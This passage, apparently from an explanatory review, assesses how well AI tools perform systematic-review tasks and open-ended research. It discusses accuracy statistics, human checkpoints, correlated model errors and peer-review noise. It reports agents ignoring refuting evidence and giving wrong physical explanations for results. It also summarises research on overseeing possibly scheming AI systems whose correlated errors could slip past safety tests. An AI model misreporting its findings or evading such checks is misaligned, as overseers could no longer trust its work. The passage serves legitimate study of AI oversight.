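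The two human reviewers of a paper agreed with each other 74% of the time. If the third person always sided with one of them, the average reviewer matched the final answer 87% of the time (74% plus half of the other 26%). GPT-5.0 would then be a little worse than a typical single reviewer. This comparison favors the humans, though, because each reviewer's own answer helped determine the final one.

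Scores for single fields ranged from 32% to 100%. The field with a perfect score recorded whether the authors state their model's purpose. The human team had answered yes for all 536 papers, so a program that always printed "yes" would also have scored 100%. The lowest score was GPT-4.1's 32% for sorting a paper's authors into sub-disciplines. GPT-5.0 scored 37% on the same field.

Zabaleta and Lin found a similar decline with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 888 papers, the best model got the publication year right 97% of the time. For fields that can have several labels, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. If a person lists calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis, and the model lists only the first two, the index is 2/3. The best models scored 0.70 on a paper's domain,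 0.61 on the review stage it automates and 0.37 on its computational approach.

Zabaleta and Lin used a language model to judge extraction for two open-ended fields, evaluation results and limitations, and corrected its scores against human judgements. The best models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that people had marked in the papers, and 25% of the limitations. Precision reached 92% for evaluation results and 82% for limitations, but only for models that extracted very little.

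| Item | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Copy a number | 97% (Zabaleta and Lin) |
| Whether the authors used a standard protocol to document their model | Find an explicit statement | 98% (Cinar and colleagues) |
| Whether the code is available | Find a link or a statement | 87% (Cinar and colleagues) |
| Main purpose of the article | Choose the best category | 70% (Cinar and colleagues) |
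| Computational approach | Apply overlapping categories | 0.37 (Zabaleta and Lin) |
| Authors' sub-disciplines | Infer them from limited information | 37% (Cinar and colleagues) |
| Limitations | Find and restate every one | 25% (Zabaleta and Lin) |

The scores from Cinar and colleagues are for GPT-5.0, and those from Zabaleta and Lin are for the best open-weight model on each item. The measures differ between rows, so the order of the scores matters more than the exact gaps. Part of the decline probably comes from the reference answers, since people also disagree more about vague categories. Zabaleta and Lin tested proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on the four fields with fixed answers, so the 30% and 25% figures don't show how much those models would have recovered.

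High precision with low recall makes omissions hard for a human checker to notice. Someone who compares each extracted limitation with the paper will find nearly all of them correct, and may approve the table without noticing that three quarters of the limitations are missing. Finding the missing ones requires reading the whole paper, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

Errors also accumulate across fields. A model that is right 70% of the time on each of six independent fields gets all six right for 12% of papers. Zabaleta and Lin used the model Llama 3.3-70B for all the stages on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the first screen, but of the 33 papers that reached extraction, four had every field correct.

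Screening held up better, partly because reviewers can write down the criteria. When Zabaleta and Lin put the inclusion and exclusion criteria into the instructions, the models' average F₂ score (which combines precision and sensitivity but gives more weight to sensitivity) on titles and abstracts was 28.8% higher than with a general request to classify the paper. They could also choose how many relevant records to risk missing. The combination of models that missed no relevant records in the test set removed about 90% of the human reading, although only 27.5% of the records it kept were relevant. Accepting a sensitivity of 95% raised that share to 45% and removed about 94% of the reading.

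Some items in a risk-of-bias assessment are easier to judge than others. A reviewer can often tell how investigators generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments from one sentence in the trial report, such as a statement that they used a computer-generated list. To assess selective reporting, which is harder, the reviewer has to compare the published outcomes with the trial's registration or protocol, then decide whether the investigators omitted an outcome because of its result. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on data from Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o did very well on abstracts, but its accuracy on risk of bias varied from one part of the assessment to another.

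This seems to conflict with otto-SR, whose risk-of-bias ratings agreed closely with the reference. On 345 studies from 12 reviews, agreement measured by Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 for ROB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, used for observational studies, and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, used for studies of diagnostic tests. Like Cohen's kappa, AC2 corrects for chance agreement, but in a different way.

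The difference between the two can be very large when most studies get the same rating. Imagine that two reviewers each rate 100 trials as low or high risk. They agree that 94 are low risk. Each also rates three trials as high risk, but not the same three. They agree on 94% of the trials, but never on a high-risk one. Each reviewer rates 97% of the trials as low risk, so for kappa the chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%. For Gwet's coefficient, which with two categories takes a simple form, it is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 5.8%:

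κ = (0.94 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ −0.03

AC2 = (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) ≈ 0.94

Agreement between the two reviewers is no better than chance by kappa but nearly perfect by AC2. Kappa can understate agreement when ratings are lopsided, so neither measure is simply wrong. But if most of the trials in otto-SR's test had the same rating, a score of 0.98 could still hide poor agreement on the few that did not, which are the ones a review team most needs to identify. AC2 can also give partial credit on scales with more than two levels, so a rating of "some concerns" where the reference has "low risk" need not count as a full disagreement.

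The reference answers differ too. Before scoring otto-SR, Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators review the original risk-of-bias ratings. When the AI's rating and the original were both defensible, the adjudicators may have chosen the AI's, which would count as an error in a comparison with the unrevised ratings. Finally, otto-SR's coefficients apply to whole tools, so high overall agreement is compatible with uneven accuracy across domains and could include a weak result on selective reporting.

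### When a second model does the checking

Some researchers use one AI model as the second reviewer for another. Cinar and colleagues suggest that if two models agree with each other more than either agrees with the human team, the human data may contain errors. Their example is a yes-or-no field for whether a study extended an existing simulation model. GPT-4.1 differed from the human team on 22.4% of papers and GPT-5.0 on 20.0%, while the two models differed from each other on 12.9%.

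These figures show how often both models contradicted the humans. Adding 22.4% and 20.0% counts every paper on which both models contradicted the humans twice, and every paper on which only one did so once. Since there are only two possible answers, the models differ from each other exactly when only one of them contradicts the humans. The share on which both did so is therefore

(22.4% + 20.0% − 12.9%) / 2 ≈ 14.8%

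or about 79 of the 536 papers. If the two models' disagreements with the humans were independent, the figure would be 22.4% × 20.0%, or 4.5%, which is 24 papers.

So either the human team was wrong about many of these 79 papers, or the two models make the same mistakes. Both models come from OpenAI, and Cinar and colleagues accept that overlapping training data, the wording of the instructions or the software that reads the PDF files could have led both models to the same wrong answers. They present agreement between models as a possible diagnostic, not as a correction of the human data. A person would have to reread the 79 papers to find out who was right, but that is far less work than rereading all 536.

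*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) relied on AI agents for much of a full survey of SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare category to a dataset. The agents screened 22,426 records under written rules. The authors checked each step of the agents' work themselves, with a different AI model, or with a second pass that could not see the earlier answers. They released the instructions and the records of these checks.

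They also had a partial reference answer of 76 papers chosen by hand. The search returned 57 of these (75%), and the agents' screen passed 52 of the 57 (91%). Some of the papers that the search missed may be older work that SMOTE draws on, which such a search need not find. With only 57 papers, the screen's true pass rate for relevant papers could be anywhere from about 81% to 96%. The 91% could also be too high for the whole corpus, because they favoured highly cited papers, and obscure ones may be harder to recognise as relevant.

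### Whether people use the checkpoints

An AI review system can require a person to approve its work before it continues. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system called CoSLR with three such checkpoints. The user has to approve the search strategy before the system retrieves anything, choose which papers to include, and validate the final report before exporting it. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short video and then spent about 15 minutes on a simplified review. Afterwards, they rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking":

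| Trust without further checking | Participants |
|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2 out of 5) | 19 (30.2%) |
| Neutral (3) | 22 (34.9%) |
| High (4 or 5) | 22 (34.9%) |

Islam and colleagues conclude from trust ratings that about a third of the participants would accept unverified output. This is plausible, but the ratings don't show what participants did. Islam and colleagues did not include deliberate errors for participants to find or observe whether anyone compared the report with its sources, so the study can't show whether the checkpoints worked. The participants also had little reason to check anything in a short session with no real review at stake.

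If the ratings do predict behaviour, the checkpoint would catch considerably fewer errors. Suppose a third of users approve a draft report without reading it, and the rest read it carefully and catch 90% of its errors. The checkpoint then catches 60% of the errors on average, although the system's log shows a human approval every time.

Participants who expected larger time savings also tended to report more trust, with a modest correlation of 0.30. Nobody had completed a full review, and the questionnaire had no option for saving no time, so Islam and colleagues interpret the expected savings partly as general enthusiasm for AI. Among those who identified as researchers, 12 of 40 gave a high trust rating, compared with 10 of the other 23. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the study can't show whether research experience makes people more careful.

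Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more than a single click to pass a checkpoint where errors would do the most damage, such as the choice of studies or the final synthesis. The user might have to open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence. This would address incomplete extraction only if the system also sent users to passages it had not cited.

### What authors must show before they rely on a tool

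In November 2025, four organisations that support systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement on the use of AI. In its published statement, Cochrane says authors can use AI tools if they can demonstrate that doing so will not compromise the methodological rigour or integrity of their synthesis. It advises authors to follow the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, the third paper of which covers how to select and use these tools.

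The review's authors must show that the condition holds for their own synthesis, so a developer's average score on other reviews is weak evidence by itself. The same model can extract publication years reliably and limitations poorly, so authors would need results for each stage and for the kinds of item they plan to extract. To get them, two people could label a random sample of the review's own records before the AI processes them. Screening requires a lot of labeling when relevant records are rare, as the sample sizes for auditing a discarded pile show. Extraction requires much less, because every included study contains something to extract.

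Few review teams have time to run such tests on every tool. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, but many had abandoned tools. The most common barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed. Their answer is CESAR, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods.

CESAR uses the adaptive platform trial design from drug research, in which investigators compare several treatments with one shared control group and can add or drop treatments without starting again. Here the treatments are AI tools and the control is conventional human reviewing. Slides on the design, published by the National Academies, describe a plan for 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The investigators allocate the tools at random and compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated versions of the same review tasks.

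Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose the first two tools from 48 submissions and kept five more in reserve. According to Cochrane, a reserve tool can enter the study if one of the first two misses the study protocol's thresholds. Cochrane also stresses that selection is not an endorsement.

The design deals with several weaknesses of the otto-SR tests. Cochrane runs the comparison instead of a tool's developer. The human reviewers work on the same updates as the AI, so both scores come from the same set of reviews. Updates also involve recent studies, and a model is less likely to have seen these studies, or reviewers' decisions about them, during training.

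The number of reviews limits the precision of the answer. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies in 12 Cochrane reviews, so 10 to 15 updates might contain around 120, and probably fewer if CESAR counts only new studies. A tool that found 114 of 120 would have an estimated sensitivity of 95%, with an interval from about 90% to 98%. That would be precise enough to distinguish the tool from human reviewers who find 82%, but not from pairs who find 97%. The reviews are also a convenience sample, and all of them are Cochrane updates whose questions and eligibility criteria an earlier team has already tried out.

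## What does open-ended research lack, and which checks fail without it?

Cochrane can compare AI tools with human reviewers because an earlier team has set each review's question, listed the records and written down the criteria. An AI scientist that picks its own question has none of these. Some of the checks used on reviews then become impossible. Others can still be run, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the work is right.

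### The question can change

If an AI scientist records a plan, as Fujimura's system does, an overseer can compare the finished paper with the plan, much as a reader compares a review with its protocol. But open research allows the question to change, so the overseer also has to judge whether each change was a good one. The overseer can't judge this from the timing of the change alone, because scientists often make discoveries by changing the question after they see a result.

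*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quasicrystals. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. The cautious choice was to treat the pattern as an error. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, until it turned out that a solid can have an orderly structure that never repeats. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011. A panel of leading crystallographers overseeing his work in 1982 would probably have told him to drop it.

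Sticking to the plan can also be a mistake. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26% of cases. If an agent keeps pursuing its original question after its data have undermined that question, its work will still match its plan, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

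*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that a new concept or measurement can add new solutions and also change the criteria by which people judge solutions. After scientists accepted quasicrystals, for instance, they could no longer rely on a repeating structure to tell whether a solid was a crystal. An overseer who applied the old test would have wrongly concluded that quasicrystals were not crystals.

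### Nobody has a list of the possible hypotheses

An auditor can estimate how many relevant studies a review missed by sampling the discarded records and multiplying the rate of missed studies by the total number discarded. An overseer can also sample an AI scientist's rejected ideas if it keeps a log of them. But no list includes the ideas it never had, so nobody can work out what share of the good ideas it found.

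One workaround would be to ask two AI systems for hypotheses and estimate the total number from the overlap between their lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. If they tag and release 100 fish, and 20 of the next 100 they catch have tags, the lake holds about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500. Suppose two models each propose 20 hypotheses and 16 appear on both lists. The same formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the models have found 24 between them, so the search looks nearly complete. But the formula assumes that the two lists are independent. If both models tend to propose the ideas that are most common in their training data, their lists will overlap for that reason, and both could be missing thousands of other hypotheses.

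Models seem to propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies the text of 50 papers in materials science and 52 in biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. They measured diversity by counting near-duplicates as roughly one idea. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

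Some of this overlap must arise because every hypothesis had to extend the same study. Even so, an overseer who consults nine more systems learns little about what the first one missed.

### Defensible analyses can disagree

When a review team writes down its criteria, a disagreement between two reviewers usually means that one of them made a mistake. In open-ended research, the agent chooses many of its criteria as it goes along, including which data to leave out and what to control for, so two competent analysts can disagree without either making an obvious error.

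In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph with a belief for or against immigration and a request to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while the others tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same data. Miao and colleagues found similar splits on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health.

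An AI reviewer read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%). Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields each judged a random 40 of the analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30. The AI reviewer passed analyses on both sides of each question at similar rates. Two analyses that find opposite effects can't both be right about the direction, so passing this kind of review is weak evidence that a conclusion is correct.

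An important limitation is that Miao and colleagues planted the beliefs, so an agent without a planted belief might drift much less. However, a partial protocol doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the AI analysts all received the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but their results still varied with the model and the persona, even among analyses that judges had approved.

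The final report also leaves out the choices that produced it. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each picked one model out of 100 to report. Miao and colleagues could see this because they had logged every round, but a reviewer who has only the report sees one reasonable analysis.

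### Each result shapes the next step

Someone who corrects a dropped minus sign in a review's table only has to rerun the meta-analysis, because the search and screening didn't depend on the pooled result.

Suppose instead that an AI scientist runs 20 experiments, and an overseer finds a bug in the second. Rerunning that experiment may take minutes. But the agent chose the 18 later experiments after seeing the wrong result, and the overseer can't tell which of them it would have run with the correct one. Finding out means restarting the project from the second experiment, and the new run may take a different path for reasons unrelated to the bug. The overseer can still redo a single stage, but that is no longer enough to correct the paper.

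### There is no answer to score against

Ding and colleagues say the hardest case is a new hypothesis that matches nothing in the literature and that nobody can test right away. No existing method can determine whether such a hypothesis is good, and they argue that the most valuable ideas are of this kind.

A particle physics experiment shows what an overseer could miss. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated light detector embedded in ice. The agent had to find out whether light arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Physicists already know a good measure, the share of an event's light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash, which is higher for muons. In five open-ended runs, the agent never found a measure that worked across the tested distances. When Eulig gave the agent the formula and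 the physics behind it, the agent used the measure correctly in five out of five runs.

In three of the five open-ended runs, the agent independently made the same mistake. It correctly saw that early light matters, but it defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. Electron events produce about eight times as much light, so they are more likely to include a few very late flashes, which stretch the event and push most of its light into the "early" part. At 10 metres, the agent's measure was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which looks like a clear success, and the agent gave an incorrect physical explanation for it. At 25 metres, both were 0.51. With the one-nanosecond window, the same data at 10 metres gave 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite order.

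Eulig could count these failures only because a sound measure was already known. Recomputing that measure on the agent's data caught all three runs, but this is impossible in a new field. A second check, which needs no known answer, is to use the agent's stated explanation to predict results under conditions the agent didn't rely on, then test the prediction. This caught the other four faulty explanations in the study, though Eulig designed both checks after seeing the failures. It can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, because a wrong explanation may predict correctly under every condition tested. The sample is small and covers one simulation, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

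Human graders can sometimes substitute for reference answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* took questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the agents' work. The authors know the subject well, and the agents can't have memorised the results. But this works only for questions that people have already studied, and the grades still depend on the authors' judgement.

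Mathematics is a partial exception. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can verify a result or return a detailed error within seconds. An overseer can therefore let an AI choose its own theorem and still be confident that the proof is valid, but the program doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

Without reference answers, researchers also cannot test the checks themselves. Repke and colleagues tested stopping rules by replaying finished reviews, but nobody can replay an open research project and count the discoveries that a stopping rule would have missed.

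### Which direction, when to stop, and what matters

A protocol also settles what to study, when the search is complete and which outcomes matter to patients. In open-ended research, someone has to make these decisions during the project, and an overseer has to assess them.

Choosing a direction is the hardest of these to score. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) paired the next steps recommended in 19 recent machine learning papers with plausible alternatives from similar papers. Eight models chose between the options in each of the 80 pairs twice, once in each order. They chose the recommended step both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a small pilot, ten people saw some of the pairs once and chose the recommended step 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

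Trehan and Chopra deliberately don't treat the original authors' choice of direction as correct, because those authors may have been limited by money or equipment, and another direction might have been better. High agreement with the original authors wouldn't prove good judgement either. In 64 of the 80 pairs, their direction was also worded more like the project description, so a program that picked the more similar text would have matched them 80% of the time and beaten every model.

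*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates judging a proposed research direction from coming up with one. Judging is easier to test because evaluators can compare a model's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The paper cites a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals in which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. But even an overseer who judged every proposal perfectly would not know about a better one that nobody had proposed.

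There is also strong evidence that AI systems have good research judgement when someone else supplies the problem and the score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine learning problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. The expert baseline was the best attempt by at least two experts on each task. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score in less than half the computing time (estimated ratio 2.3, interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is much better than Trehan and Chopra's results on choosing directions would suggest, though they tested older models. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and didn't measure the choice of problem. So these results don't show that an overseer could trust the same model to decide what to work on.

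Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because no statistical test can show how much remains to be found. In a second version of Eulig's experiment, the agent had to follow a five-step process that included challenging its own conclusions. All five runs computed a version of the right measure. The best windows were between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds, but four of the runs tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or longer, so they saw little difference between the particles and dropped the idea. In a review, the equivalent mistake would leave unread records that someone could sample. The agent's reports instead described a reasonable idea that it had tried and rejected.

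Whether a result matters may take years to find out, and an easily computed score can be misleading in the meantime. Bisht and colleagues give the example of GNoME, an AI system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged them by their computed stability. Outside chemists checked whether a selection of the structures were new, could be made and had practical uses, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests. Only 736 of the structures had been made independently by the time the predictions were published. A similar problem affects which topics researchers choose. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty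 of data and something easy to measure.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that these gaps could make AI research dangerously misleading even if the AI systems are trying to do good work. All four work at the British government's AI Security Institute. They write about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the plan they consider, AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people or agents combine the findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

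Bowkis and colleagues first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. The paper's examples include steering a body of research and deciding what to conclude from an indirect measurement about the thing people care about.

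By this scheme, most of a systematic review is fairly crisp, with exceptions such as judging selective reporting. Open-ended research contains many more fuzzy decisions, such as choosing which behaviours to test for, and agents often make them in the middle of tasks that look crisp.

If people's judgement on a task is consistently flawed, agents that learn from it will make consistent mistakes, and the people reviewing the work are likely to miss them. Bowkis and colleagues call the resulting mistakes in individual papers output-level failures. Aggregation-level failures happen when people combine the papers. For example, ten papers might each provide some evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory is wrong, they may all fail at once. The uncertainty reported in each paper can be correct while people place far too much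 confidence in the combined conclusion.

Human research has both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research could be harder to find. Most of them apply outside alignment research too, but not all equally:

| Reason | The argument | Research in general |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss | Applies where people grade the work; weaker where an experiment or a program does |
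| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors unlike human ones, and reviewers don't know to look for them | Probably applies |
| More correlated research | Agents share the same parameters, training and data, so their errors coincide | Applies, with the most direct evidence |
| Research volume | More papers mean more hidden connections between them | Applies |
| Arguments people can't evaluate | Solutions for AI systems far more capable than people may depend on concepts that people can't follow | Mainly concerns future systems |

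Their example of an alien mistake is an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but reviewers might not think to check file names.

These are reasons to expect more hidden errors, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether AI research contains more of them than comparable human research. The evidence is better for correlated errors than for the other arguments. Eulig's three runs made the same mistake, although they all used the same model. In Bisht and colleagues' experiment, models proposed similar hypotheses even when they came from different companies. On volume, each analysis in the immigration study took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so producing many plausible analyses is already far cheaper than having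 experts review them.

### Can later research correct the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that many sciences can recover from the bad judgment of individual scientists. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon this idea. Physics recovered because people could test its hypotheses. Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

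They argue that alignment research can't depend on this kind of correction. If an assessment wrongly concludes that a very capable AI system is safe, people may deploy it, and it could do catastrophic damage before anyone finds the error. They conclude that agents have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. This step of the argument depends most on the subject of the research. An error about battery materials wastes money and time, but someone will eventually build the battery and see that it doesn't work. An error in a drug trial can kill people, so regulators demand several rounds of testing before approval. The argument applies to other research to the extent that people act on results before they can test them and can't undo the damage.

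The concession also depends on later researchers making different mistakes. Bisht and colleagues compare AI systems with science as a whole rather than with individual scientists, and note that a human researcher who is wrong faces critics and attempts at replication. If AI systems share the same blind spots, having more of them check the work is unlikely to provide the same correction. AI could therefore weaken error correction even in sciences that have corrected their errors well so far, especially if people check a smaller share of the results.

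Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, and the other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Both still require combining evidence whose errors may be related.

### Five tests that share one measure

The effect of related errors can be large. Suppose that a developer runs five tests for a particular flaw in an AI system, and that each test misses the flaw 30% of the time when it is present. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

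0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

or about one in 400. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests rest on the same invalid measure. They might all ask the system about its intentions, for example, when its answers have nothing to do with what it does. In that case, every test misses the flaw. Otherwise, the tests work as before. The probability that all five miss it is now

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 10.2%

which is about 42 times higher. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps:

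| Tests, all of which miss the flaw | Independent tests | 10% chance of a shared invalid measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

A sixth test that uses an unrelated measure, and also misses the flaw 30% of the time, would reduce the 10.2% to about 3.1%. More tests of the original kind could never reduce it that much. The same problem would arise outside AI safety, for example in five drug trials that all relied on the same faulty blood test.

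The 10% is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same errors in a simpler setting. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses in cases where a trusted answer existed. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

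n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Among the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). The correlation between leading models and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07, but a mixed panel of eleven models was right slightly less often by majority vote (91.5%) than the three leading models alone (93.3%).

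Hossain and colleagues could calculate these correlations because they had trusted answers for every pair. An overseer of open-ended research usually has no such answers and must guess the chance that the tests share an invalid measure. In the example, the probability that all five tests miss the flaw nearly equals that guess.

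## How have AI agents done on open-ended research questions?

Open-ended research has no reference answers, so researchers have had to judge AI agents' work in other ways. Some have submitted AI-written papers to peer review. Others have asked experts who had already studied a question to grade an agent's answer to it, counted how many findings of a withheld paper the agents rediscovered, or checked an AI-written report statement by statement. Agents look much better by some of these methods than by others.

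### Acceptance by a conference

In peer review, other researchers read a paper and advise a conference or journal on whether to accept it. This seems a natural test for an AI scientist, since human scientists have to pass it too. Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist, and one passed a workshop's acceptance threshold. How much weight its score deserves depends on whether other reviewers would have made the same decision.

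NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2021, its organisers copied a random 10% of the submissions and sent the two copies of each to separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report what happened to the 882 papers that were still under review when the authors received their first reviews:

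| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 203 |
| Both committees rejected it | 462 |
| The authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often than that, but they were closer to chance than to full agreement.

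Agreement looks worse for accepted papers. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were of papers the other committee had rejected. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. Stricter selection didn't improve agreement. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists.

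Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many papers are borderline. The rate falls to 16.0% if we don't count disagreements where a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. The first NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, was smaller and gave similar results, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

Repeating such an experiment means reviewing hundreds of papers twice. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead uses public reviews from another conference, ICLR, for 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree. Its statistical model separates differences in quality between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. Huang also compared the model with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per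 paper, the model gave 21.9%, while the experiment found 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers, so the model probably understates the disagreement. This is an exploratory preprint by one independent researcher, but it suggests that the NeurIPS results weren't peculiar to one conference.

Acceptance is even weaker evidence when we don't know how many papers a developer submitted. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Suppose each paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, about the same as a paper that one NeurIPS committee had already rejected. A developer who submits ten has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers may also miss errors, because NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main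 arguments but not to verify every line.

### Grading by people who had studied the same question

In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and had each paper's authors grade the agent's answers as they would a conference submission. The first question is whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and adjust each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The second is how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a budget they thought was sufficient.

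The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to helper agents. For each question it had $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, its own virtual computer and access to the web. It had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six when the agents reported that their drafts still weren't good enough. They intervened two other times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable text. The original authors rejected both papers:

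| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

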